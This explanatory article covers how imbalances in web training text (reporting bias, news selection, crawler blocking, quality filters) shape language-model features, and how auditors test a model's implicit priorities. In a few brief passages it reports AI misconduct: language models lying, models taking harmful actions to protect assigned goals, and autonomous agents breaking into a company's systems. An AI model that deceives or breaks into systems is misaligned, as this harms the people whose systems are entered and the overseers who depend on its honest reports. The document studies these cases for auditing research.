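# How biases in training data become learned features of AI models, and how a model's implicit priorities are audited

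## What it means for a model to learn a bias in its data

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns which subjects matter and how disputes between states usually end from its training corpus, the body of text it is trained on, rather than from rules written by its developers. No corpus covers the world evenly. Some of the imbalances leave traces in the network's internal computations, and some of those traces affect the answers people get when they ask for facts or advice. Researchers who audit models try to find out which traces affect the answers, and how strongly.

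### Learning by prediction

Developers first cut text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. As Türkoğlu explains in *Large Language Models* (2026), training reduces the error in these predictions by adjusting the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it computes. GPT-3, an influential early model, has 175 billion weights.

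Pretraining is the first and largest stage of this work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Teams have already selected the data by this point, since they filter out harmful content, delete duplicates and try to improve the coverage of topics and sources.

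The objective is simple enough to write out. At each position in the corpus the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and pretraining lowers the average penalty. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, points out what the best predictor would be if a network could represent any function at all. It would be a table of frequencies:

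p(next token | context) = (times the context occurs with that token after it) ÷ (times the context occurs)

Suppose the words "the border talks" occur 1,000 times in a corpus and "collapsed" follows them 700 times. The ideal predictor gives "collapsed" a probability of 0.7, regardless of what share of real border talks collapse.

Real models only partly resemble such a table. Izzo tested the Pythia models, a public family with up to 12 billion weights, on a sample that overrepresented passages that recur in the corpus. For about a fifth of the sample, the predictions matched the corpus frequencies almost perfectly. For the rest, the gap varied widely, with a long tail of large differences. The match generally improved with model size and more training. Some gap is expected because models often handle contexts that never occur in the corpus, and a frequency table has no predictions for those.

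Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on chosen examples, human preferences or rewards. It adds the biases of a second, much smaller group of people. About 40 labellers, most of them English speakers, supplied the preferences for InstructGPT, an early assistant that Türkoğlu describes.

### Activations and features

A model processes its input through layers of computation to make a prediction. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for a piece of text, called an activation. If the list has 4,000 numbers, the activation is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as that the text is in French, that the speaker is angry, or that two states are close to war. Researchers often look for a feature as a direction in this space. The further a text's activation lies along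 that direction, the more strongly the model represents the property. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a single activation as lying along thousands of directions at once, to varying degrees. The usual example of a direction comes from older word models, in which the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman".

Not all features appear to work like this. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and models that arrange numbers along a spiral. The survey also shows how much finding a feature depends on naming it correctly. In one study, researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to recover a property from activations, on a model of the board game Othello. Probes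 for black stones against white ones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. An auditor who searches for the wrong concept can easily conclude that the model doesn't represent the feature at all.

### Biased against what?

Dataset bias is a difference between how often something appears in a corpus and how often it appears in a stated reference distribution, which may be the events of the world, the make-up of a population or everything people write. The claim that a corpus is biased has no definite meaning until someone states the reference. "Bias" is neutral here, in the older sense of "deviation from a standard". Danks and London (2017) used this sense in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, where they attributed part of the confusion about algorithmic bias to some people using the word to describe and others using it to condemn.

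*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) gives the example of a translation model that exactly reproduces the properties of its training data. The model has no bias relative to that data but may have plenty relative to society. The paper's formula for bias makes the choice of reference explicit. To apply it, one counts the associations of interest, scales the counts into shares p, and takes their distance D(p, p₀) from a set of reference shares p₀. The default distance is the sum of the absolute differences, but other measures can be used. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), for example, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

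The distance between a corpus and a reference depends on which reference is chosen, as an invented case shows. A foreign ministry consults a model about a border dispute. In the model's corpus, 70% of the accounts of earlier disputes concern ones that turned violent, whereas only 10% of actual disputes did. If the reference is actual disputes, the distance is |0.7 − 0.1| + |0.3 − 0.9| = 1.2, out of a maximum of 2. But writers find wars more interesting than settlements, so if the reference is everything people have written about border disputes, the distance may well be zero.

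A language model also models what people write. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the model's target as the relative frequency of a passage among all passages of the same length in a language. The ministry's model could match these frequencies exactly and still mislead any official who treats its probabilities as forecasts.

Real news coverage shows gaps of this size. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared causes of death in the United States with the coverage of death in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. According to Ara's short newspaper piece *What do we die of?* (2025), which gives some of the figures, heart disease accounts for 29% of deaths and 4.1% of the New York Times's coverage of death, while terrorism accounts for less than 0.001% of deaths and 18% of the coverage. In the study's methodology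 note, Acisu (2025) says the team never expected the two to match exactly. It is hard to see why they should, since a newspaper exists to report what is out of the ordinary. The problem arises when somebody later uses the same text as a record of how often things happen.

The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "bias" by default to mean social bias, which covers stereotypes, hostility towards a group and failure to recognise a dialect. Social and statistical bias often overlap, but either can occur without the other. For example, a corpus that overrepresents wars need not disadvantage any social group, and a model could learn to pass over women for engineering jobs from a corpus that reflects today's labour market perfectly.

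Researchers have to test a model to show that it has learned a bias in its training data. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tested models on tasks that included judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a standard dataset for this task, 2,368 training examples with the word "nobody" are labeled "contradiction" and only 13 have any other label, although the word alone does not determine the right answer. The researchers separated test examples that follow such patterns from examples that break them. A model that had not learned the patterns would do equally well on both. On two of the three datasets they studied, the models did better on the examples that follow the patterns, by a margin that chance would produce less than once in 10¹⁶ trials. The researchers then reweighted the training examples to make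 single words less predictive of the labels. The effect shrank but did not go away, possibly because pairs of words still carried the information. Balancing a dataset for one kind of pattern therefore does not guarantee that a model trained on it will be free of the bias.

### Frequency, salience and weight in decisions

In the border case, the neighbouring state has moved a guard post two kilometres forward. An official asks the model to choose between calling the other capital, seeking outside mediation and sending troops, and the model recommends sending troops. The explanation that it does so because its training data is full of wars combines three claims that need separate evidence.

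Frequency is how often something appears in the corpus, where 70% of the accounts describe violence. Salience is how strongly the model's activations represent the feature "this may turn violent" as it processes the request. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measure salience as the share of the variation in a model's activations that a feature's value explains. Weight is how much the recommendation would change if the feature were absent or weaker.

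Information can be common in the training data, strongly represented in the model, or influential on its output without being the other two. Copyright notices are extremely common in web text but have no bearing on military advice. The model may represent very strongly that the official writes in French and yet give the same advice in English. A rare item, such as one mention of a defence treaty, may determine the advice. Experiments with small models support this distinction. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks represent an easy feature far more strongly than a hard one even when they compute both perfectly. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a model that relies on only one of the three variables that can be decoded from its activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues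 (2026) argue that researchers should test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing or changing it and checking whether the later computation changes as they predicted.

An implicit priority is a consideration that regularly outweighs others in a model's choices, although the model was not instructed to put it first. The definition concerns only outcomes and attributes no wishes to the model. A single recommendation of troops does not establish a priority for force, since the facts of the case may have justified it. The ministry would have to vary the dispute, for example by making the intrusion smaller, mediation cheaper or the neighbour stronger, shuffle the order of the options, and count how often the model still recommends the military one. If it does so in 90 of 100 versions, including those in which mediation costs nothing and has usually worked, the case for an implicit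 priority is strong.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, also treat a priority as a relative ordering that shows only when values compete. They gave ten models 1,440 questions each, all built on such conflicts, and compared the answers with the same models' responses to a psychological questionnaire about values in the abstract. Relative to other values, benevolence and tradition stood higher in the conflicts than on the questionnaire for all ten models, while conformity stood lower for nine. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) similarly describes the wider literature as evidence of structured priorities that depend on how researchers elicit them. A claim such as "the model puts security first" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the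 kind of question that produced the result.

### What auditors do and what they need to see

An audit is a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set in advance (Cen and Alur, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). What an auditor can find out depends on their access, which Casper and colleagues divide into three types in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Black-box access lets the auditor send queries and observe outputs, white-box access lets them inspect the weights and activations, and outside-the-box access covers training data, code and documentation.

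These kinds of access correspond fairly well to the distinctions in the border case. The corpus would show an auditor how frequent violent disputes are, the activations would show how salient violence is when the model processes the official's request, and repeated queries would show which consideration wins. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum an audit needs. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture and the training method, so data alone cannot establish how a particular model behaves, whereas outputs come from the model in use. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having access to its weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component. A crash test shows that the car fails but may not show why.

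A behavioural audit uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while an interpretability audit reads or changes its activations. One interpretability tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. Steering adds or removes a feature's direction while the model computes, to see how the output changes. Model diffing compares two models internally to find features that only one of them has. To check whether any of these methods work, researchers deliberately train a tendency, called a planted bias, into a test model and see whether auditors find it.

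How much extra access helps an auditor depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to act as auditors and varied what information they received. When the auditors estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries helped a good deal and access to hidden layers hardly helped, because the quantity is a difference between average outputs. When they tried to detect a developer passing off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another, they did no better than chance with outputs alone. In detecting lies by language models, auditors given 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored slightly higher than those given 3,000 transcripts without any (0.92 against 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Even with full access, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent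 from the auditors' training. Counting how often a consideration wins resembles the group comparison, so a behavioural audit with enough well-chosen queries should do it tolerably well, but explaining why the consideration wins is a different task.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report on third-party assessment of the leading AI companies, finds that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data or model internals.

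*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a top level of access that would include activations and a detailed breakdown of the training data, but treats it as experimental. Outside access remained limited even after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days on seven agreed questions, without permission to query the main model involved. Researchers who want a model's outputs, weights and training data together generally have to work with models such as Pythia, which are far smaller than the ones a ministry would consult.

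## How training text comes to over-represent some subjects

An event reaches a model's training corpus only if someone chooses to write about it, an outlet or website publishes the account, a crawler collects the page and the developers' filters keep it. Developers then decide how much of each kind of text to use. Any of these steps can introduce an imbalance, and later steps may enlarge or shrink it.

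### What people write down

Reporting bias is the discrepancy between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) illustrated it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* using about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, in which "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. In the same text, people are described as late about fifteen times as often as they are described as on time.

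Researchers give two reasons why text over-represents some subjects. The first comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers say as much as their listeners need and no more. Readers already know that people breathe and that a man usually has two legs, so writers rarely mention either. The second is that writers choose what readers will care about. A report on a forest fire covers the homes and people lost but rarely the chipmunks that died. Even something unusual, such as an odd scratch on somebody's arm, goes unreported if readers won't care about it.

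Crashes show how large the effect can be. American cars crashed 4.3 million times in 2006, and the web text mentions car crashes 1.7 million times. Planes crashed 83 times, counting any event that damaged the aircraft, and the text mentions plane crashes 604,000 times. That is roughly 0.4 mentions for each car crash and 7,300 for each plane crash. The comparison is crude because the text also covers other years and countries, but correcting for this is very unlikely to close the gap.

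Text contains some evidence about what is normal. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A system that learned from such sentences could partly correct for reporting bias. Even so, references to a plane that crashed far outnumber references to a plane that landed.

### What outlets publish and readers click

News organisations are even more selective. In the comparison of deaths with news coverage described earlier, Our World in Data found that homicide's share of the New York Times's coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. The Washington Post and Fox News covered causes of death in similar proportions, so a corpus that balances left-wing and right-wing outlets would still have this imbalance.

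Readers tend to click more on negative headlines. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed experiments from 2013 to 2015 in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded how many clicked. After filtering, the data covered 12,448 experiments and 205 million headline views. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%.

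The effect is small and concerns wording. Every experiment held the story constant, so the results do not show that readers prefer wars to settlements. Among negative words, those expressing sadness attracted clicks, those expressing fear put readers off, and those expressing anger had no clear effect. Upworthy was also unusual in specialising in headlines of this kind. The experiments support the idea that publishers have a commercial reason to write negatively, but they can't explain a ratio of 43.

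Most sentences in a corpus can be positive even if it gives violent events far more space than their number would suggest. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, a second study of the Upworthy data, cites evidence from large and varied collections of text that people tend to use positive language.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 1 dispute in 100 turns violent, and that a violent dispute receives 50 times as much text as a peaceful one. If each peaceful dispute gets one page, the 99 peaceful ones fill 99 pages and the violent one fills 50. Violent disputes then make up 50/149, or about 34%, of the text on disputes. In general, if v is the share of disputes that turn violent and r is the ratio of text per violent dispute to text per peaceful one:

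share of text = (v × r) ÷ (v × r + 1 − v)

Anyone who took the pages for a random sample of disputes would overestimate the risk of violence 34-fold, although every page might be accurate.

The ratio r is the product of the ratios at each stage. Writers might produce ten times as much text about a violent dispute as about a non-violent one, and websites might publish or reprint that text five times as often, which makes r 50. If a filter then discards half the text on violent disputes and none of the rest, r falls to 25 and the share to 25/124, about 20%. An auditor who knows the ratio at only one stage cannot work out the final share.

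### What crawlers collect

Most developers start with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of over 300 billion web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. Websites can also use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may read which pages. Compliance is voluntary, but the main AI companies' crawlers respected the file in 2025 tests.

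Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected robots.txt files, in which sites list the crawlers they block, from the million most visited websites. Only 4% of shopping sites blocked GPTBot, the crawler that gathers training data for OpenAI, compared with 34.2% of a separate set of 3,668 news outlets. Among outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check scores high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked it, compared with 3.7% of those scored low. Blocking also varies with political leaning. Some newspapers, including the Washington Post and Le Monde, allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but block others, so AI companies can collect different news from the same web.

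The effect of blocking on finished corpora is harder to establish. In FineWeb, a cleaned English subset of Common Crawl, the share of text from highly factual sources fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. Blocking spread during the same period, but other changes to the web could have contributed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that a recent billion-token sample of Common Crawl resembled the popular web in its languages and subjects, except that it had less adult content and more German. Blocking seems to affect which sources supply the news more than how much text each subject gets.

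### What filters keep and how developers mix it

Raw crawls contain a lot of rubbish, and developers remove most of it. The simplest filters use lists of banned websites and words. Developers used such lists to build C4, an influential corpus of English web text. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news.

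Filtering changes the balance of subjects even when nobody intends it to. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) compared a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Filters had removed many of the shopping pages from C4 and FineWeb, so news, health and law made up a larger share of what remained.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, reduces over-representation to some extent. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) ignore numbers, punctuation and links when they compare paragraphs, so texts that differ only in their numbers count as copies. If forty newspapers reprint one agency report on a battle, such a method should leave a single copy, but it would keep all forty accounts if each newspaper's reporter wrote their own.

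Newer filters score each page for quality. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how two of these filters change a corpus of 200 billion tokens of English web text. Simple filters and deduplication had already reduced the corpus from 1.6 trillion tokens. The FineWeb-Edu filter predicts how a language model would rate each page's educational value. DCLM-fasttext selects pages that resemble a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4.

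The researchers also looked for the best mixture of subjects. They trained 512 small models on random mixtures, fitted a statistical model that predicts benchmark performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance. They did the same for formats. The last column of the table gives the result when they optimized for two benchmarks together: MMLU, which tests knowledge and problem solving, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense.

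| Share of text (%) | Before selection | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext | Mixed for two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Topics* | | | | |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 | 25.5 |
| *Formats* | | | | |
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
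| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 4.5 |

Both filters reduce the share of news articles and raise the share of politics. Under DCLM-fasttext, the shares of comment sections and nonfiction writing (which includes essays and editorials) also grow by half or more. A model trained on that selection probably learns about politics less from reporters and more from people giving their opinions, although the published shares do not show the formats of the political pages.

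The choice of benchmark matters as much as the choice of filter. Politics makes up 9.6% of the mixture when it is chosen to suit MMLU alone and 5.5% when it is chosen to suit HellaSwag alone, while science and technology makes up 26.3% for MMLU and 2.3% for HellaSwag. Developers have good reason to make such changes, since in Wettig and colleagues' tests, choosing topics and formats to suit both benchmarks raised a one-billion-parameter model's average score on nine tasks from 51.6% to 54.6%. They warn that the predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not suit larger models. "Quality" here means usefulness for particular tests, so a developer who pursues it may change how much of the data is about politics without having considered the subject.

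### What the corpora contain

Before selection, no subject dominates the English corpus. The largest of the 24 topics are entertainment, politics, finance and business (7.5%), and sports and fitness (7.3%). Personal blogs are by far the largest format, ahead of product pages and news articles.

Corpora in smaller languages can look very different. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues collected 17 billion words in seven languages by crawling the South Slavic web in 2024. News is the most common genre in all seven, making up over 70% of the Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin texts and 30–40% of the Croatian and Slovenian ones. Five of the 17 news topics (sport, politics, the economy, culture and entertainment, and human interest) make up about 60% of the news in each language. Sport is the most common topic in most of the languages, and every topic outside these five makes up less than 10% of the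 news in each.

The 70% and the 9% for English news articles are not directly comparable, because one is a share of texts and the other a share of tokens, and the English scheme puts editorials, interviews and organisations' announcements in other categories. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that editors' choices of subject affect a model's Bosnian training text more than its English training text.

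All these figures depend on automatic labels. For the English corpus, Wettig and colleagues had a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, assign one topic and one format to each of about 100,000 pages. They then trained small classifiers to imitate it and ran them on the whole corpus. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the classifiers matched it on 93.5% of topics and 91.8% of formats. That threshold excludes 14% of topic labels and 21% of format labels. The scores also measure only agreement with the large model, which may itself be wrong. Allowing one topic per page is another problem, because a page on how sanctions affect banks has to count as either politics or finance.

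In the South Slavic corpora, the genre labels are more reliable than the topic labels. The genre classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.94 out of 1 on three of the languages, while the topic classifier scored about 0.75 on a test set that included two of those three. The team used the topic labels only for news texts because nobody had tested the topic classifier on other genres.

The labelling method can matter far more than these scores suggest. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that 0.01% of C4's documents are toxic according to a word list and 5.75% according to a classifier that flags a document if any sentence looks toxic. C4's developers had already filtered the dataset with a word list, so a second list was bound to find little.

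### How much of the text is about conflict

No one appears to have directly measured how much of any pretraining corpus concerns war or disputes between states. The topic studies do not settle the question, because the English scheme puts geopolitics under politics, together with elections, protests and social issues, and the South Slavic figures cover only the five largest news topics.

The closest measurement comes from Mendu and colleagues, who had GPT-4o label pages for several kinds of harm, including "hate and violence". They separated pages that promote hate and violence from pages that only discuss or report it. Together, these make up 1.4% of pages in Common Crawl, 3.1% in C4 and 3.8% in FineWeb. Almost all of the increase comes from discussion and reporting, which rises from 1.2% of pages in Common Crawl to 3.5% in FineWeb. This is consistent with the larger share of news in the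 filtered corpora.

These percentages cover a category that combines hate speech, extremism and riots, so they don't measure how much of the data is about conflict. An article about a border treaty, for example, would presumably fall outside the category. The figures also count pages, which vary in length. The labels are weak here too. When experts checked a sample, 27% of the pages that GPT-4o had marked as promoting hate or violence did not do so, and it had missed 39% of those that did. Much of the confusion came from pages that only report violence.

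*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) presents a public corpus of 23.6 billion web documents, each with a subject code modelled on library classification. It uses the codes to show that mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. Researchers could now count the documents on war or international relations in the same way. The count would describe only that corpus and not the training data of particular models, which even developers who release their models' weights rarely disclose.

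To show that a corpus over-represents violent disputes, researchers would also need to know how many disputes turned violent, how many ended quietly, and how much text covers the quiet ones. Quiet disputes are the hardest to find, because a disagreement that two governments settle quickly may leave no text.

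## How patterns of word co-occurrence become directions inside a model

The clearest account of how a corpus shapes learned features comes from research on word2vec, a 2013 method far simpler than a language model. Word2vec gives each word in its vocabulary an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that stays the same wherever the word appears, whereas a language model's activations change with the context. Because word2vec learns only from which words occur near each other, researchers can follow almost every step from the text to the embeddings.

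### Measuring departure from chance

Draw a word at random from the corpus, together with one of its near neighbours. P_ij is the probability that the pair consists of words i and j, and P_i is the probability of drawing word i. If writers scattered words at random, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. The matrix M* is a table with a row and a column for every word, and each entry records how far a pair departs from chance:

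M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) ÷ ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

Suppose "ceasefire" and "artillery" occur together three times as often as expected by chance, so that P_ij = 3 P_i P_j. The top and bottom of the fraction are then both 2 P_i P_j, and the score is 1.0. A pair that occurs together as often as expected by chance scores 0, a pair that never occurs together scores −2, and no pair can score more than 2. When the ratio of P_ij to P_i P_j is moderate, the score is close to the ratio's natural logarithm, which is 1.1 in this case.

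M* measures how often two words occur together relative to chance, not raw frequency. Two very common words score 0 if they occur together only as often as chance predicts, while two rare words that always turn up in the same few articles score almost 2.

### What word2vec learns

Word2vec trains on real pairs of neighbouring words and on random pairs. It adjusts the embeddings so that the dot product of two words (multiply their embeddings number by number and add up the results) is high for real pairs and low for random ones. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which embeddings this produces. They replaced the penalty that word2vec's training reduces with a simpler approximation. In its plainest form, and leaving out a constant, the penalty for a pair of words is then

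¼ (P_ij + P_i P_j) × (w_i · w_j − M*_ij)²

where w_i is the embedding of word i. The second bracket is zero when the dot product equals the pair's score in M*, so training pushes the dot products towards M*.

The embeddings can capture only part of the table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, while 10,000 embeddings of 200 numbers each contain only 2 million numbers. Karkada and colleagues proved that if every pair is weighted equally, the best embeddings with d numbers per word consist of the top d eigenvectors of M*.

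An eigenvector of the table M* is a list of numbers, one per word. Multiplying it by M* scales every number by the same factor λ, its eigenvalue. In practice, an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue corresponds to a broad pattern of word co-occurrence, such as a group of words that share a subject. Each of these eigenvectors becomes a direction in the embedding space, and a word's position along direction k is its number in the k-th eigenvector times √λ_k.

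The researchers tested this on 2 billion words of English Wikipedia and interpreted each direction by listing the words closest to it. The first direction in word2vec's own embeddings corresponds to biography, with neighbours such as "jones", "scott" and "gary". The second corresponds to government ("council", "national", "republic") and the third to geography ("adjacent", "located", "built"). Fighting ("combat", "enemy", "naval", "artillery") comes eleventh, and tenth in the simplified version of the method. By the hundredth direction, the neighbours no longer share an apparent subject.

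The approximation reduces accuracy only slightly. Embeddings computed directly from M* solved 66.3% of a standard set of word analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Embeddings computed in the same way from the logarithms of the ratios solved only 8.4%, because those logarithms approach minus infinity for pairs that hardly ever occur together.

### Which directions come first

The theory also predicts when each direction appears. If the embeddings start out small and random, they grow along one direction after another. The growth along each is S-shaped, and its timing depends on

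t_k = (1/λ_k) ln(λ_k / s_k(0)²)

where s_k(0)² is the initial spread of the embeddings along direction k. By time t_k the spread has reached about half its final value, which is λ_k. (Karkada and colleagues proved this for embeddings that start out aligned with the eigenvectors. Their extension to random starts is a derivation with some steps still to be made rigorous.)

An invented corpus shows what makes an eigenvalue large. Suppose twenty words belong to the subject of war, and every entry in M* for two of them, including each word with itself, is 1.0. Two other words belong to beekeeping and have the same score with each other and with themselves. All other entries are 0. The war direction then has an eigenvalue of 20 and the beekeeping direction an eigenvalue of 2, because a block of ones has an eigenvalue equal to the number of words in it. If s_k(0)² is 0.0001 for both,

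- war: t = (1/20) × ln(20 / 0.0001) ≈ 0.61
- beekeeping: t = (1/2) × ln(2 / 0.0001) ≈ 4.95

The model therefore learns the war direction about eight times sooner. At time 0.61, the spread along the beekeeping direction has grown only from 0.0001 to about 0.0003, far below its final value of 2. If training stopped soon afterwards, or if the embeddings could hold only one direction, the model would have no usable direction for beekeeping, even though the two beekeeping words are as closely associated as any two words about war.

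### Where raw frequency enters

The war direction comes first because war governs how twenty words occur together, not because the corpus mentions war more often. More text on a subject can even lower the scores. For example, some words might appear only in passages about war and occur independently of each other within them. If those passages fill a tenth of the corpus, two such words occur together ten times as often as they would by chance and score 1.64. If the passages fill a third, the ratio is 3 and the score falls to 1.0, because a passage about war is less distinctive when more of the corpus is about war.

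Over-representation can still do harm, because the ideal next-token predictor described earlier assigns violence a probability that matches its frequency in the corpus. The example shows that the same text affects the strength of a direction and the probability of an outcome separately, so an auditor cannot infer one from the other.

Raw frequency can also affect the directions in two ways. First, Karkada and colleagues kept only the 10,000 most common words, so a subject with more coverage will probably have more words in the vocabulary, which raises its eigenvalue. Second, the penalty weights each pair by (P_ij + P_i P_j). If two pairs both score 1.0 but one is a hundred times more common, an error in the more common pair's dot product adds a hundred times as much to the penalty. The theorem removes this second effect by giving every pair the same weight.

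Word2vec itself removes only part of it, by randomly discarding some occurrences of very common words. A word that makes up 5% of the text keeps about 16% of its occurrences. Words that each make up less than about 0.25% of the text keep all of theirs, and these include nearly every word tied to a particular subject. Karkada and colleagues found that the equal-weight solution still matches word2vec closely, but nobody has a formula for what the model learns under most other choices of weights.

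### Months in a circle

Language models arrange the months of the year in a circle, as they do the days of the week. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced the circle back to a regularity in text. Relative to chance, how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the gap between them. January and February behave like July and August. Mathematicians call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount changes nothing:

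P_ij = P_i P_j × C(distance between i and j)

where C is a function that falls as the distance grows. In the part of M* that covers the months, each row is then the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves. The strongest pair completes one cycle a year, so month m has the coordinates cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), up to a common scale. Plotted together, the twelve months form a circle with March opposite September.

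Historical years run in a line rather than a cycle, so by the same reasoning they should form an open curve. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the curve closely follows this prediction, except for kinks at the years of the two world wars. The researchers attribute the kinks to the large number of articles about the wars, which make those years unlike their neighbours. Heavy coverage of one subject rarely has such a visible effect on how a model represents another.

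In one experiment, the researchers set all the month–month entries in M* to 0, as if months occurred together only by chance. The months' embeddings still formed a circle in the right order, even though each embedding had only 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The dot products between months also came close to the erased scores.

This is because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs near "December" more than near "August", and the opposite is true of "beach". These words place the months relative to one another even if no text mentions two months together. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. In an idealised version of the problem, the researchers proved that the relevant eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Erasing the 144 month–month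 entries changes the table by a fixed amount, so its effect on the leading directions vanishes as the number of seasonal words increases.

Such a deletion achieves little in the war example. Setting all the scores among four of the twenty words to 0 lowers the eigenvalue only from 20 to 19.3 and delays the direction's appearance from time 0.61 to 0.63. A model that keeps only this direction still gives any two of the four words a dot product of 0.71, although their score in the table is now 0, because their scores with the other sixteen words remain. In the beekeeping example, the same deletion would remove the direction entirely, because no other words are about beekeeping.

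### What this suggests about filtering by keyword

The months experiment suggests that filtering a corpus with a list of banned words will not remove a subject's direction if many words outside the list are related to that subject. A filter that discards pages containing "invasion" or "airstrike" would leave pages about refugees, rationing, veterans and sanctions. A model could still learn a direction for war from these pages, and a few mentions of "invasion" that the filter missed might be enough to place that word along it.

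The comparison is not exact, because the researchers edited the table and did not delete any sentences. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months would also remove the other words in those sentences, and it could push the month–month scores below 0. A filter that discards whole pages would remove even more text. But Karkada and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Chiang and colleagues did delete sentences. After they removed every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen", word embeddings could still complete analogies involving that pair. A topic classifier like those used to label web corpora, which considers the whole page, should therefore remove a subject more thoroughly than a word list does, although neither experiment tested such a classifier.

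### From word embeddings to language models

The theorems so far concern word embeddings. For full language models, researchers have mostly found patterns that resemble the theorems' predictions. The symmetry paper tested Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, on the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by each month. The model's activations formed the predicted circle. "May" fits badly in word embeddings because it is also a verb, but the model places it correctly once the prompt makes the meaning clear. The theory does not cover such effects of context. The strongest direction is also not always the meaningful one. For American states, it separates two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, so the paper excludes it from its comparison.

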